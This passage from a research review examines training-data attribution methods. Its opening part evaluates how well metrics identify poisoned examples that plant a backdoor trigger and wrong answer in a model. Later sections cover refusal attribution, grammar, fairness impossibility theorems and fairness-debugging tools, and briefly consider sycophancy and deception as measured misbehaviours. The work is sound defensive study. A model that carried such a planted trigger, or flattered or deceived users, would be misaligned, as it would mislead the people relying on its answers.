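Removing the decoys instead left the rate at about 81%. This confirms that the poisoned examples caused the behaviour, and that ranking by answer logit had identified enough of them.

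The retraining check is less sensitive than AUPRC, though. The ranking by answer margin missed a quarter of the poison and still did as well as a perfect ranking, presumably because the remaining 126 or so examples were too few to teach the trigger. The check can distinguish a working metric from a useless one, but may not separate two that are both good enough. It can also mislead when there are few training runs. Removing the examples that LESS selected with the whole-response loss took out about as much poison as random removal, yet the average rate fell to 62%. The spread across the three runs is consistent with two rates near 79% and one near 28%. In that case, a developer who had done only the run near 28% would have concluded that the attribution worked.

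All of these results depend on the developer already knowing the trigger and the wrong answer it produces. Li and colleagues tested what happens without that knowledge by changing the prompts and the target answer. On prompts without the trigger, TracIn's AUPRC for the planted answer's logit dropped from 0.872 to 0.308. On prompts with the trigger but with the correct answer as the target, it was 0.061. That is close to 0.052, the lowest possible value with a tenth of the data poisoned, so nearly all the poisoned examples were at the bottom of the list. This is expected, since they lower the correct answer's logit. A developer who removed only the examples at the top of the list would have kept nearly all the poison, even though the ranking had separated it from most of the clean data.

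### A better metric or an easier one to estimate

When a method finds more faults with one metric than with another, that metric may represent the behaviour better, or the method may estimate the training data's influence on it more accurately. The first experiment includes a clear case of more accurate estimation. When Li and colleagues compared the linear approximation of a gradient step with the step itself, the approximation got worse for the loss and the hard margin as the step grew, but stayed accurate for the logit, which in a linear classifier is linear in the parameters.

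The wrong-label experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The logit helped TracIn but not LiSSA, though it should have helped both if it were simply the better representation of trusted performance. The methods may describe different retraining processes, for which different metrics are best, or each may have its own pattern of errors. The difference may also arise because the gradient of the loss almost vanishes on pictures the model already classifies with confidence, so the scores depend heavily on the few difficult ones, while the gradient of the logit does not shrink in this way. Telling these possibilities apart would require computing the exact influence for each metric in the same network, which would take thousands of retraining runs.

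The corrupted answers are better evidence that the metric itself matters. With the same model, data and method, the explanation loss was among the better metrics for one kind of fault and nearly useless for the other. If a metric did well only because it was easier to estimate, it should have done well on both.

### Changing the prompts

Li and colleagues mostly varied the scoring rule, whereas Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, varied the prompts and found more stability. They studied when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses a request. Their metric comes from a regression that uses 75 features of the model's internal activations to predict the log-probability of a reply opening with "I can't". A training example's score is how far one gradient step on it pushes the regression's weights in their current direction. They scored 200 examples, half refusals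 of harmful requests and half helpful replies to harmless ones.

They fitted the regression on three sets of prompts: 5,326 harmful prompts; 3,986 harmful prompts, half refused and half answered; and a mixed set of 2,500 harmful and 2,500 harmless prompts. The rankings of training examples from the two harmful sets had a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.862 and shared 40 of their top 50 examples. Their correlations with the ranking from the mixed set were lower, between 0.627 and 0.721.

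Spearman correlations tend to be higher than Kendall's τ for the same data. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a Spearman correlation of 0.862 corresponds to a τ of about 0.67, and the range for the mixed set corresponds to about 0.45 to 0.53. Adding harmless prompts therefore changed the ranking about as much as replacing the loss with the logit did in Li and colleagues' two image classifiers. The comparison is loose because the models are very different, but it suggests that the choice of prompts deserves as much attention as the scoring rule.

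The high figure for the two harmful sets is also weak evidence because they share many prompts. When Habibi and colleagues drew three smaller sets of 2,000 harmful prompts, the results were much less consistent. The gap between the average scores of the refusal examples and the helpful ones ranged from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, so which group seemed to reinforce the model's refusal pattern more depended on the sample. The regression is also a rough surrogate. On the mixed set it predicted refusals correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome.

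### Planted faults as an answer key

Planted faults let researchers check whether a ranking is right, but only if the planted examples are the ones that matter. Research on grammar gives reasons to doubt that they are. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without sentences containing a given construction, such as reflexive pronouns. They kept the test sentences that only the model trained on the full data got right, then checked whether attribution identified the filtered-out training sentences.

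They also compared two metrics on the same models. One was the loss on a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", and the other subtracted the influence on the incorrect version, "The boy hurt herself". The two metrics ranked training data fairly similarly for some constructions and for facts about the world. For reflexives and for words like "anymore" that need a negation, the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the relevant training data. Most of what a model needs to predict "The boy hurt himself" has to do with boys and injuries, and the subtraction cancels this out.

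Even with the subtraction, for the model trained on the most text, at most 30% of the top ten sentences for reflexives contained the construction. The share was clearly higher for models trained on less text. A keyword search scored 100%, but it had an advantage because the answer key was itself largely based on particular words. Many of the sentences counted as misses were relevant in a less direct way. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it could still teach a model that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns.

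Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested such indirect evidence by removing it. They measured influence with a smooth surrogate for accuracy on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, based on the difference in log-probability between the two. The surrogate gives most weight to pairs the model gets wrong or only just right. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than it did after removing similar sentences at random.

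It also fell further than it did after removing 60,000 sentences that contained the phenomenon, in the five cases with enough such sentences to test. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Dai and colleagues chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their influence. Still, for 14 of the 15 phenomena, fewer than a fifth of the 60,000 most influential sentences were direct examples. Counting only direct examples as correct would have marked most of the list as errors, including sentences whose removal did the most damage.

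*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) uses synthetic data to test attribution for models of tables. It draws the same distinction between where an example came from and what the model would have done without it, and compares attribution scores with both the recorded origin of the data and the effect of removing data and retraining.

For the planted trigger, the examples labelled as poison are the ones that caused the behaviour, because removing them removed it. Real misbehaviour seldom comes with such labels. In the career advice dataset, no label marks the examples that spread the harm to other subjects, so a developer cannot use AUPRC to choose a metric. Retraining can show which ranking lowers the misalignment rate most, but the developer must first decide how to measure misalignment.

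## Why fairness criteria conflict, and what the theorems say about data

Researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about how to measure fairness, and they have proved that some of the proposed criteria cannot all be satisfied at once. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a program some American courts use to score how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Both statements were true, and Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that the pattern ProPublica found follows from the equal accuracy Northpointe defended, given that the two groups reoffended at different rates.

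### Four criteria and one bank

Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants from group A, of whom 500 would repay, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 300 would. A group's base rate is the share whose true label is positive (here, those who would repay), so the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3. The bank approves 500 applicants from A, of whom 350 would repay, and 300 from B, of whom 210 would.

Statistical parity requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. It fails here because the bank approves 50% of A and 30% of B.

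Equalized odds requires both error rates to be equal across groups. The false negative rate (FNR), the share of repayers whom the bank rejects, is 30% in both groups. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-repayers whom the bank approves, is 30% in A (150 of 500) but about 13% in B (90 of 700), so equalized odds fails as well.

Predictive parity requires the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of approved applicants who repay, to be the same in both groups. The PPV is 70% in both, so the criterion holds.

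Calibration applies to a score, not to a yes-or-no decision. A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, 70% of the applicants who score 0.7 repay, and likewise for every other score. Chouldechova uses a weaker version, in which the share who repay at each score must be the same in both groups but need not equal the score. A calibrated score can still violate predictive parity once the bank approves everyone above a cut-off, because the two groups' scores may be distributed differently above it.

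### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova's result comes from counting. In a group of N applicants with base rate p, the bank approves p(1 − FNR)N repayers. For every approved repayer there are (1 − PPV)/PPV approved non-repayers, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N non-repayers in the group gives

**FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)**

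With a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3, the last two factors multiply to 0.3. The first factor is 1 when the base rate is 0.5 and about 0.43 when it is 0.3, so the FPRs are 0.30 and about 0.13, as in the example. If the base rates differ and PPV is the same in both groups, FPR and FNR cannot both be equal across the groups.

The conflict arises only when a model makes some false positives. A bank that never approves a non-repayer has a PPV of 1 and an FPR of 0 in both groups, whatever their base rates, even if it rejects many repayers. COMPAS produces many false positives, and in Chouldechova's data 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the error rates had to differ between the groups at every cut-off where the score satisfied predictive parity.

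Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They ask for calibration within groups, for the same average score among repayers in both groups, and for the same average score among non-repayers. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly. To see why, note that calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. If repayers score y on average and non-repayers score x, then

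p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, so x = p/(1 − p) · (1 − y).

x and y must be the same in both groups, but p/(1 − p) differs between them, so the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to a loan officer as much as to an algorithm.

Statistical parity and equalized odds conflict too. Write TPR for the true positive rate, 1 − FNR. The bank approves a share p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR of a group, so if both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the difference in approvals is

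(p_A − p_B) · (TPR − FPR).

With unequal base rates, this is zero only if TPR equals FPR. The bank then approves repayers and non-repayers at the same rate, so its decisions are useless. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give a mortgage example with base rates of one third and one tenth. Approving 30% of repayers and 30% of non-repayers in each group satisfies both criteria. A better classifier, which approves 70% of repayers and 30% of non-repayers in each group, approves 43% of the first group and 34% of the second. They note that auditors often rely on statistical parity because it needs no record of who would have repaid, and they recommend checking the base rates first.

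### How large the conflict has to be

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a lower bound on this last conflict. For yes-or-no decisions, the gap in approval rates plus the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR. The quantity TPR − FPR measures how well the classifier separates the two kinds of applicant, and the bound holds using either group's TPR and FPR.

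The table shows three ways the bank could treat group B. In all three, the bank approves 50% of applicants in group A (70% of repayers and 30% of non-repayers), and 70% of those it approves repay.

| Criterion satisfied | Share of B approved | Repayers approved | Non-repayers approved | Approved applicants who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity | 30% | 70% | 13% | 70% |
| Equalized odds | 42% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
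| Statistical parity | 50% | 78% | 38% | 47% |

In the last two rows, TPR − FPR is 0.4, so the gaps must total at least 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percentage points. All 8 points are in the approval rates under equalized odds and in the error rates under statistical parity. An impossibility theorem can therefore hold exactly even when the unavoidable gap is fairly small.

### What follows for removing training data

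The theorems limit which classifiers can exist for a given population. Deleting training data and retraining changes the classifier but not the base rates of the test population. So no deletion can bring every gap to zero unless those base rates are equal or the new model is perfect or useless. A developer who plans to remove data until every fairness metric passes may never finish. In the loan example, no model with a TPR − FPR of 0.4 can meet a limit of 3 points on the approval gap and on each error gap, since 3 + 3 is less than 8. The bound does not rule out a limit of 5 points.

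A model that approves 40% of applicants at random satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds, so a developer who monitors only those two metrics while deleting data would accept a useless model. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) proves that ordinary training tends to produce scores that are calibrated by group, and that the closer a learned score comes to the best possible one, the more strongly it violates equalized odds and statistical parity. Deleting mislabelled examples could therefore make a model more accurate while widening the gaps in error rates between groups.

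Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the two groups' data differ at all, a model that satisfies every fairness criterion on a finite list will still fail some other criterion, even when the base rates are equal. That criterion may be one that nobody cares about, and the remaining difference may be tiny. In the COMPAS data, the difference was too small to measure once two criteria were satisfied, but these were the mathematically most informative criteria rather than the familiar ones defined above.

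The theorems do not imply that changing the fairness criterion changes which training data is held responsible. An influence score describes how a metric would change from its current value, whereas the theorems limit the values that several metrics can take together. Suppose the bank moves from the first row of the table to the second. The approval gap falls from 20 points to 8, and the false positive gap falls from 17 to 0. Training data that had caused both gaps would rank high under both metrics, which would conflict only when the approval gap reached the 8-point limit. Predictive parity, however, worsens throughout the move, until 70% of approved applicants repay in one group and 50% in the other.

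The relation between the scores can be written down. If each gap is the rate in A minus the rate in B, then for any classifier

**approval gap = p_A · (TPR gap) + (1 − p_A) · (FPR gap) + (p_A − p_B) · (TPR_B − FPR_B)**

This is Matsui Smola and Smola's decomposition for yes-or-no decisions. The weights depend only on the test population, so a training example's influence on the approval gap is the same weighted sum of its influences on the three terms. In the loan example the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. An example that widens both error gaps will usually widen the approval gap too. Rankings by statistical parity and by equalized odds can still differ, because an example may widen one error gap and narrow the other, or change how well the model distinguishes repayers from non-repayers in group B. Experiments that trace unfairness to data can measure how often this happens in trained models.

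### Replies to the impossibility results

Many critics accept the proofs but deny that exact equality matters. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed FPR, FNR and PPV each to differ by up to 5 points between groups. They found many combinations of rates that meet all three limits when the base rates differ by less than 20 points, and they say that differences of 10 to 15 points are common. In the loan example, if group A's rates are fixed and B's FNR and PPV stay within 5 points of them, the identity limits B's FPR to about 17%, against 30% in A, so the three limits cannot all be met. If B's base rate were 0.4 instead of 0.3, B could meet all three with an FNR of 25%, a PPV of 65% and an FPR of 27%.

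Bell and colleagues' tests on five real datasets are limited evidence, because their search for a set of people whose selection would meet the limits used each person's true outcome. A successful search shows that a fair selection exists, but a model without access to the outcomes might not find it. Even a small difference in base rates did not guarantee that a fair selection existed. For one Ukrainian school exam, with base rates of 4% for girls and 11% for boys, no selection of any size met the limits. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) take a more practical approach in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, adjusting the decisions of an existing model. They report simultaneous improvements in statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, with little loss of performance.

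Another response is to choose the criterion according to the harm at stake. Chouldechova considers statistical parity hard to justify for predicting reoffending but suitable for hiring and admissions. The choice also affects profit. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) used about 300,000 American credit scores to calculate how much of its maximum profit a lender would keep under each criterion. The lender would keep 99.3% with a single cut-off for all races, 92.8% with equal false negative rates alone, 80.2% with equalized odds and 69.8% with statistical parity. Some criteria can be combined, but the result is unattractive. *On Fairness and Calibration* shows that calibration is compatible with only one equal-error requirement, and that meeting that requirement along with calibration does no better than replacing some of an existing classifier's predictions with random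 ones.

The philosopher Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* goes further, arguing that none of the usual criteria, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for fairness, because a plainly fair and optimal predictor can violate all of them even when base rates are equal. To see how this can happen with error rates, suppose everyone in one group has a 60% chance of repaying a loan, while in another group half have a 90% chance and half have a 30% chance. Both base rates are 60%. A lender who knows these chances exactly and approves everyone above 50% approves all the non-repayers in the first group and one in eight in the second. The lender applies the same rule to everyone with the best possible information, and the error rates differ only because the second group is easier to predict. A reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute holds that Hedden's argument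 does not apply to most machine learning systems in use. Hedden also allows that a violation can be evidence of unfairness. For data attribution, this suggests investigating a gap between groups before deleting the training data that contributes to it.

Other writers would change the decisions based on the score, or the inequality in the population. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among defendants who don't reoffend, the expected difference in penalty between the two groups is then the range of penalties (maximum minus minimum) multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. Halving the range would halve this difference without changing the classifier. If a high-risk score leads to support instead of punishment, people wrongly scored as high-risk may even benefit. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021)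 proposes that reformers address the inequality that makes the base rates differ, as well as the decision procedure. Neither remedy involves the classifier's training data, so no attribution to that data would have identified either one.

### Whether measures of misalignment obey such an identity

Chouldechova's identity holds because its quantities all come from the same four counts: approved and rejected repayers, and approved and rejected non-repayers. Rates of sycophancy, deception and harmful advice usually come from different prompts and separate judgements, so no such identity links them, and a model could score zero on all three. If removing some data lowers one rate and raises another, the cause is specific to that model and its training, and only an experiment can identify it.

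Some alignment metrics have counts in common, but this does not make them conflict. For example, the usual misalignment rate and the share of all answers that are both coherent and misaligned can reach zero together.

The theorems do apply when a metric compares how a model classifies cases from two groups with different base rates. Suppose experts make correct claims 90% of the time and novices 60% of the time. An assistant agrees with 95% of correct claims and 15% of false ones, no matter who makes them, so it agrees with experts 87% of the time and with novices 63% of the time. A developer who defines sycophancy as agreeing more often with people who claim expertise would measure a gap of 24 points in a model that ignores status. By the decomposition above, the gap equals the difference in base rates (0.3) times the model's ability to separate correct claims from false ones (0.8). Training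 examples that improve this ability equally for both groups would raise the metric, so they would be among the implicated data, and deleting them would make the assistant worse.

The identity also applies to judges and other detectors of misbehaviour. Suppose a judge looks for deception in two models, one deceptive in half of its answers and the other in 30%, with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 for both. It wrongly flags 30% of the first model's honest answers and 13% of the second's. (Psychometricians study a related problem, whether a score means the same thing in different groups, under the name of measurement invariance.)

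The tension between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is only analogous to these results. It arises within a single population of requests, so it does not involve a difference in base rates, and it would disappear if a model could tell the two kinds of request apart perfectly. The theorems would apply directly only if the developer compared refusals between groups with different shares of harmful requests, such as requests in two languages.

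Within one population, the conflict arises because the model separates the classes imperfectly. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, explains that each cut-off on a score gives one combination of true and false positive rates, and that moving the cut-off traces out a curve. A model that refuses more harmful requests by lowering its cut-off also refuses more harmless ones, but a model that separates the two better has a better curve. Deleting training data could move the model along its curve or change the curve itself. Removing examples of refusals indiscriminately might only make the model refuse less of everything, while removing examples where it refuses harmless requests might improve the whole curve. The developer has to measure both rates after retraining to find out which happened.

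Some of the conflict may remain however the data is changed. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a classifier cannot distinguish people whose recorded features are identical. Similarly, if a nurse and a poisoner ask about a lethal dose in the same words, with no other context, no training data will enable the model to answer one and refuse the other.

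## Studies that trace unfairness to training data under several criteria

Tracing several fairness gaps in the same trained model can show whether different fairness criteria point to different training data. Surve and Pradhan (2024) make the most direct comparison in *Example-Based Explanations for Random Forests Using Machine Unlearning*. Their system, FairDebugger, searches for the training data responsible for unfairness in a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. They ran it separately for statistical parity, predictive parity and equalized odds.

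A random forest has no gradient, so the influence formula does not apply, and FairDebugger estimates the effect of removing whole subsets of people who share one or more attributes, such as men with bachelor's degrees. A subset's responsibility is the percentage by which its removal shrinks the absolute gap between two groups. The search starts with single attributes and combines them, discarding combinations that are too small or whose removal reduces the gap less than removing the subsets they came from. To avoid training a new forest for every candidate, FairDebugger uses DaRE-RF, a type of random forest that can delete examples by regrowing only the affected parts of its trees.

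Surve and Pradhan tested three datasets. German Credit has 1,000 people labelled as good or bad credit risks, and the groups are older and younger people. Adult Income has 45,222 people labelled by whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, and the groups are men and women. Stop-Question-Frisk has 72,546 police stops in New York labelled by whether the officers frisked the person, and the groups are racial. For each criterion, the table gives the most responsible subset among those containing 5% to 15% of the training data, and how much of the gap was eliminated by removing it.

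| Dataset | Statistical parity | Predictive parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Overdrawn account and many dependants (97.79%) | Older people in management, self-employment or highly qualified jobs (25.28%) | Five subsets tied (100%) |
| Adult Income | Men with bachelor's degrees (51.89%) | Women with bachelor's degrees (2.32%) | Married executives and managers (95.86%) |
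| Stop-Question-Frisk | All women (100%) | All women (100%) | All women (100%) |

### How different the lists are

On Adult Income, the subset held responsible is men with bachelor's degrees under statistical parity and women with bachelor's degrees under predictive parity. But removing these women from the training data reduces the predictive parity gap by only 2.32%, and removing any other subset on the list reduces it no further. This suggests that no subset of this size contributes much to that gap, so the result is weak evidence that these women are responsible for it.

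On Adult Income, the top five subsets for statistical parity and equalized odds have no entry in common, but two different descriptions can cover many of the same people. Some of the married executives, for example, are presumably men with bachelor's degrees. Four of the five equalized-odds entries are groups of executives and managers (married, middle-aged, white, and all of them). The sizes of these subsets imply that at least 83% of the married executives are also in the white subset, so the four entries are closer to one finding than to four.

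The reductions are reported only for the criterion used in each search, so the lists do not show how removing the men with bachelor's degrees affects the equalized-odds gap. In this dataset 31% of men and 11% of women have the positive label. The theorems therefore imply that a forest that satisfies equalized odds must still have an approval gap of about 20 points multiplied by the difference between its true and false positive rates. If that difference is 0.5, the gap is 10 points. Removing the married executives nearly closes the equalized-odds gap and slightly improves accuracy, so it probably leaves a considerable approval gap.

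On German Credit, the three lists have no subset in common, and Surve and Pradhan conclude that no particular subset causes a large bias under several criteria at once. On Stop-Question-Frisk, by contrast, statistical parity shares four of its five subsets with equalized odds and two with predictive parity. One possible reason is that the approval gap combines the two error gaps with a term proportional to the difference in base rates, and that difference is smallest on Stop-Question-Frisk (8 points, against 10 on German Credit and 20 on Adult Income). But three datasets are too few to test this explanation, and the German Credit lists may differ for a simpler reason.

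### Five subsets, each responsible for the whole gap

On German Credit, removing any one of five subsets of the training data eliminates 100% of the equalized-odds gap. One subset consists of unskilled residents with long loans, and another consists of people with short loans and no known property, so the two have no members in common. Since each is responsible for the whole gap, responsibility in this sense can't be read as a share of it. Even after choosing a fairness criterion, a developer can find several subsets that each fully account for the unfairness.

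Such results are easy to get with a small test set. The reported subset sizes are all multiples of 1/800, which suggests 800 people in the training set and 200 in the test set. Surve and Pradhan's introductory example has a gap of about 10% between older and younger people. If 41% of the test set is younger, as in the full dataset, changing the decision for about eight younger people would close a gap of 10 points. Equalized odds depends on even smaller groups. Only about 30 of the younger people in the test set would be bad credit risks, so changing one of their decisions would shift the false positive rate for younger people by more than 3 points.

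FairDebugger also searches many subsets and measures their effects on the same test set it uses to report the results. If the effects are noisy, the top-ranked subsets will tend to be those that benefited from chance. A useful control would be to remove random subsets of the same sizes and count how often the gap closes. Surve and Pradhan did remove 1,000 random subsets from German Credit, but did so to check whether the fast deletion method agreed with retraining.

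In that check, the two methods differed by up to 25% for subsets with 5% to 15% of the data, the size range in all the lists. DaRE-RF is supposed to be exact, meaning that deleting examples produces the same distribution of forests as training without them. If it is, the difference must come from randomness in training, and a second run could change the results by a similar amount. Noise of that size could reorder the German Credit list for predictive parity, where the reductions range from 19% to 25%. The reductions are single figures without error bars.

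Exact ties at 100% are also suspicious. Equalized odds requires the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate to both be zero, and two small groups of different sizes seldom have exactly equal rates. A forest that approved everyone would have no gaps, but its accuracy would be the same whichever subset was missing, and the five accuracies differ. The ties may come from the way the two gaps were combined. Signed gaps can add up to zero if one group has the higher true positive rate and the other has the higher false positive rate.

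*Explaining Fairness Violations using Machine Unlearning* (Surve and Pradhan, 2025), the published version of the work, keeps the three criteria and adds two datasets, one on income in California and one on medical care. It states that the reported reductions come from newly trained forests, so errors in the fast estimate affect which subsets are listed but not the percentages reported for them. The paper also notes that fairness metrics are not additive across subsets. In the earlier Adult Income results, for example, removing the married executives reduces the equalized-odds gap by 96%, but removing all executives reduces it by only 88%.

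### Removing all the women

Removing all the women, who make up 6.5% of the Stop-Question-Frisk training data, reportedly eliminates all three gaps and lowers accuracy by 1.78%. The criteria compare racial groups, so this removal does not delete either of the groups being compared.

The result is hard to reconcile with the impossibility theorems. In the full dataset, 38% of one racial group and 30% of the other have the positive label, and a random test set should have similar base rates. With unequal base rates, a forest can satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds only if its predictions contain no information about the labels. The share of positive predictions that are correct then equals the base rate in each group, so the predictive parity gap is 8 points.

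All three gaps could be zero if the forest never predicted the positive label and the code treated the undefined predictive value as zero. Such a forest would be right about 65% of the time, so if the reported loss in accuracy is correct, the original forest was right about 66% of the time, barely better than always predicting the negative label. Alternatively, Surve and Pradhan may have used a non-standard metric or rounded the gaps before computing the percentages. The result does not show, in any of these cases, that removing women made a useful forest satisfy all three criteria.

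Even if the numbers were right, few developers could defend the deletion. The forest would learn only from men but still classify women, and none of the three metrics compares its errors on women with its errors on men. The average loss in accuracy is small, but the loss for women could be large. If the test set has the same share of women as the training data and the whole loss falls on them, the forest loses at least a quarter of its correct predictions about women.

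Sex lost all its importance as a feature after the deletion, which Surve and Pradhan count in the deletion's favour. The loss was inevitable because a forest trained only on men cannot split on sex.

### Responsibility per person removed

One way to discourage large deletions is to penalise them in the score. Gopher, an earlier system by Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, also describes subsets by shared attributes, but it works with differentiable models such as logistic regression. If F is the gap before removing a subset and F′ the gap afterwards, the subset's responsibility is

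**R = (F − F′) / F**

and its score is R divided by its support, the fraction of the training data it contains. Gopher then goes down the ranking and skips any subset that overlaps too much with one it has already chosen, which would have removed much of the repetition among FairDebugger's executives.

On German Credit, women aged 45 or over make up 5% of the training data, and removing them reduces the statistical parity gap by 55.2%, which gives a score of about 11. Older men who had repaid all their credit make up 6.25% of the data, and removing them reduces the gap by 35.8%, which gives a score of about 5.7. Pradhan and colleagues justify the penalty for removing more data with an extreme case, in which deleting the whole dataset leaves a classifier that guesses at random and is perfectly unbiased.

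The penalty favours efficient deletions, which are not always the most informative ones. Adult Income records household income for married people, and more of its married people are men, so part of the apparent gender gap is an error in the labels. Removing everyone who is married, about 47% of the data, almost completely eliminates the statistical parity gap. Pradhan and colleagues say this subset is missing from their list because its score is low. But by the formula it should score about 2.1, while the subset that Gopher ranked first for a neural network scores only about 1.5 when the model is retrained. The more likely reason is that Gopher ranks subsets by estimated influence, which they report greatly underestimated the true effects in that network.

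Gopher supports statistical parity, predictive parity and equality of opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. But Pradhan and colleagues compare these criteria only on how accurately influence functions estimate the effect of removing training data, and they report the most responsible subsets only for statistical parity.

Their results still help show how much of the variation in FairDebugger's lists comes from the criterion. Both systems analysed German Credit for statistical parity between older and younger people, with a minimum subset size of 5%. Gopher's top two subsets consist of older people, while none of FairDebugger's top five mentions age. The systems used different models and scoring rules, so this comparison doesn't isolate one cause, but it shows that the lists can change completely under the same criterion. A simpler method that Pradhan and colleagues used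 as a baseline was even less stable, producing different subsets depending on which of two software libraries fitted the logistic regression.

### A surrogate that makes two criteria identical

Developers can also build a fairness criterion into training, by adding a penalty for unfairness to the loss. Wang, Wang and Liu (2022), in *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*, ask how each training example then affects the model's predictions. To first order, removing example i changes the model's score for person j by

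**(η/n) · Θ(i, j) · [ℓ′(i) + λ c(i)]**

Here η is the learning rate, n is the number of training examples and λ is the weight of the penalty. The term ℓ′(i) is the rate at which the loss on i changes with the model's score for i, and c(i) is the corresponding rate for the penalty. The neural tangent kernel Θ(i, j) is the dot product of the gradients of the scores for i and j, and it measures how much a change to the score for i changes the score for j. The formula resembles Li and colleagues' decomposition, but the fairness criterion now alters the training signal, whereas in FairDebugger it altered only the metric.

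The influence of the constraint is the part of the formula with c(i), so two constraints with the same c have exactly the same influence. Wang and colleagues compute c for simplified versions of the criteria, in which the penalty is the total score of one group minus the total score of the other, divided by n. Suppose that group A has both the higher true positive rate and the higher false positive rate, as these versions measure them. In a loan example, the values of c are:

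| Constraint | Repayer in A | Non-repayer in A | Repayer in B | Non-repayer in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal true positive rates | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Equalized odds (the sum of the two) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Statistical parity | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The last two rows are identical because, by their Corollary 4.1, imposing equalized odds has the same influence as imposing statistical parity when one group has both the higher true positive rate and the higher false positive rate. If A had the higher true positive rate and B the higher false positive rate, the second row would change sign, and the two constraints would have the same influence for repayers but opposite influences for non-repayers.

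The equality depends on the simplification. A true positive rate is an average over a group's repayers, so each repayer should count for one divided by the number of repayers in that group. The bank in the previous section had 500 repayers among 1,000 applicants in A and 300 among 1,000 in B. With the weights multiplied by 1,000, statistical parity still gives 1 to everyone in A and −1 to everyone in B. Equalized odds now gives 2 to everyone in A, −3.33 to repayers in B and −1.43 to non-repayers in B, so a repayer in B counts more than twice as much as a non-repayer there. The two sets of weights are proportional only if half of each group repays.

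Leaving out the group sizes also distorts statistical parity. Men make up 67.5% of Adult Income, so a model that gave everyone a score of 1 would have a simplified gap of 0.35, even though it treats men and women identically. Wang and colleagues resampled the dataset to balance both the labels and the groups, which should largely remove this problem. But balanced groups have equal base rates, and fairness criteria conflict mainly when base rates are unequal. The corollary is therefore a result about one family of surrogates. A developer who finds that two criteria trace unfairness to the same data should check whether the surrogates have removed the difference between the criteria.

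The experiments use only statistical parity, so they do not test the corollary. They do show that the examples with the most influence are not always the ones to delete. Wang and colleagues removed the examples whose fairness influence was closest to zero, then trained on the rest with the constraint. On Adult Income, they got the best balance of accuracy and fairness by keeping only 20% to 40% of the data. When they kept less than 10%, the gap became large again.

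### Changing examples instead of deleting them

Deletion is only one possible change to the data, and it can do a lot of damage when the dataset is small. Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, estimate what would happen if a training example had a different label, different features or a different group membership. Replacing an example z with an altered version z′ amounts to deleting one and adding the other, so in this reference's notation the predicted change in the metric is

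**[I(z′) − I(z)] / n**

Changing group membership is harder than changing a label, because the features may have to change too. Editing the sex field alone does nothing if the model does not use it as an input, and a woman's other features might have been different had she been a man. Yao and Liu train a generative model to map the features of one group onto those of the other while keeping each person's profile as similar as possible, then use the original classifier to assign the new label. Yao and Liu describe this as a practical approximation and do not claim that it recovers what would really have been different about the person.

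They tested statistical parity, equality of opportunity and equalized odds on an artificial dataset and three real ones, using surrogates that do divide by the group sizes. For each criterion, they replaced the most influential examples and retrained the model ten times. All three gaps fell substantially. Changing labels worked very well on the real datasets. Changing group membership helped in most cases, especially for statistical parity, which depends on group membership and predictions but not on the true labels. The best repair may therefore depend on the criterion as well as the dataset. These results don't show whether the three criteria select the same people.

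Changing labels succeeds partly because, as Yao and Liu note, reversing a label is a more abrupt change than the other two, which produce more natural examples, so it tends to have more influence. A label is therefore not necessarily wrong just because reversing it would close the gap. Still, there is some evidence that the method responds to real errors. Changing labels did little on the artificial dataset, where all the labels were correct, and became more effective after Yao and Liu added errors. When they planted wrong labels in Adult Income at different rates for men and women, the highest influence scores identified them with high precision.

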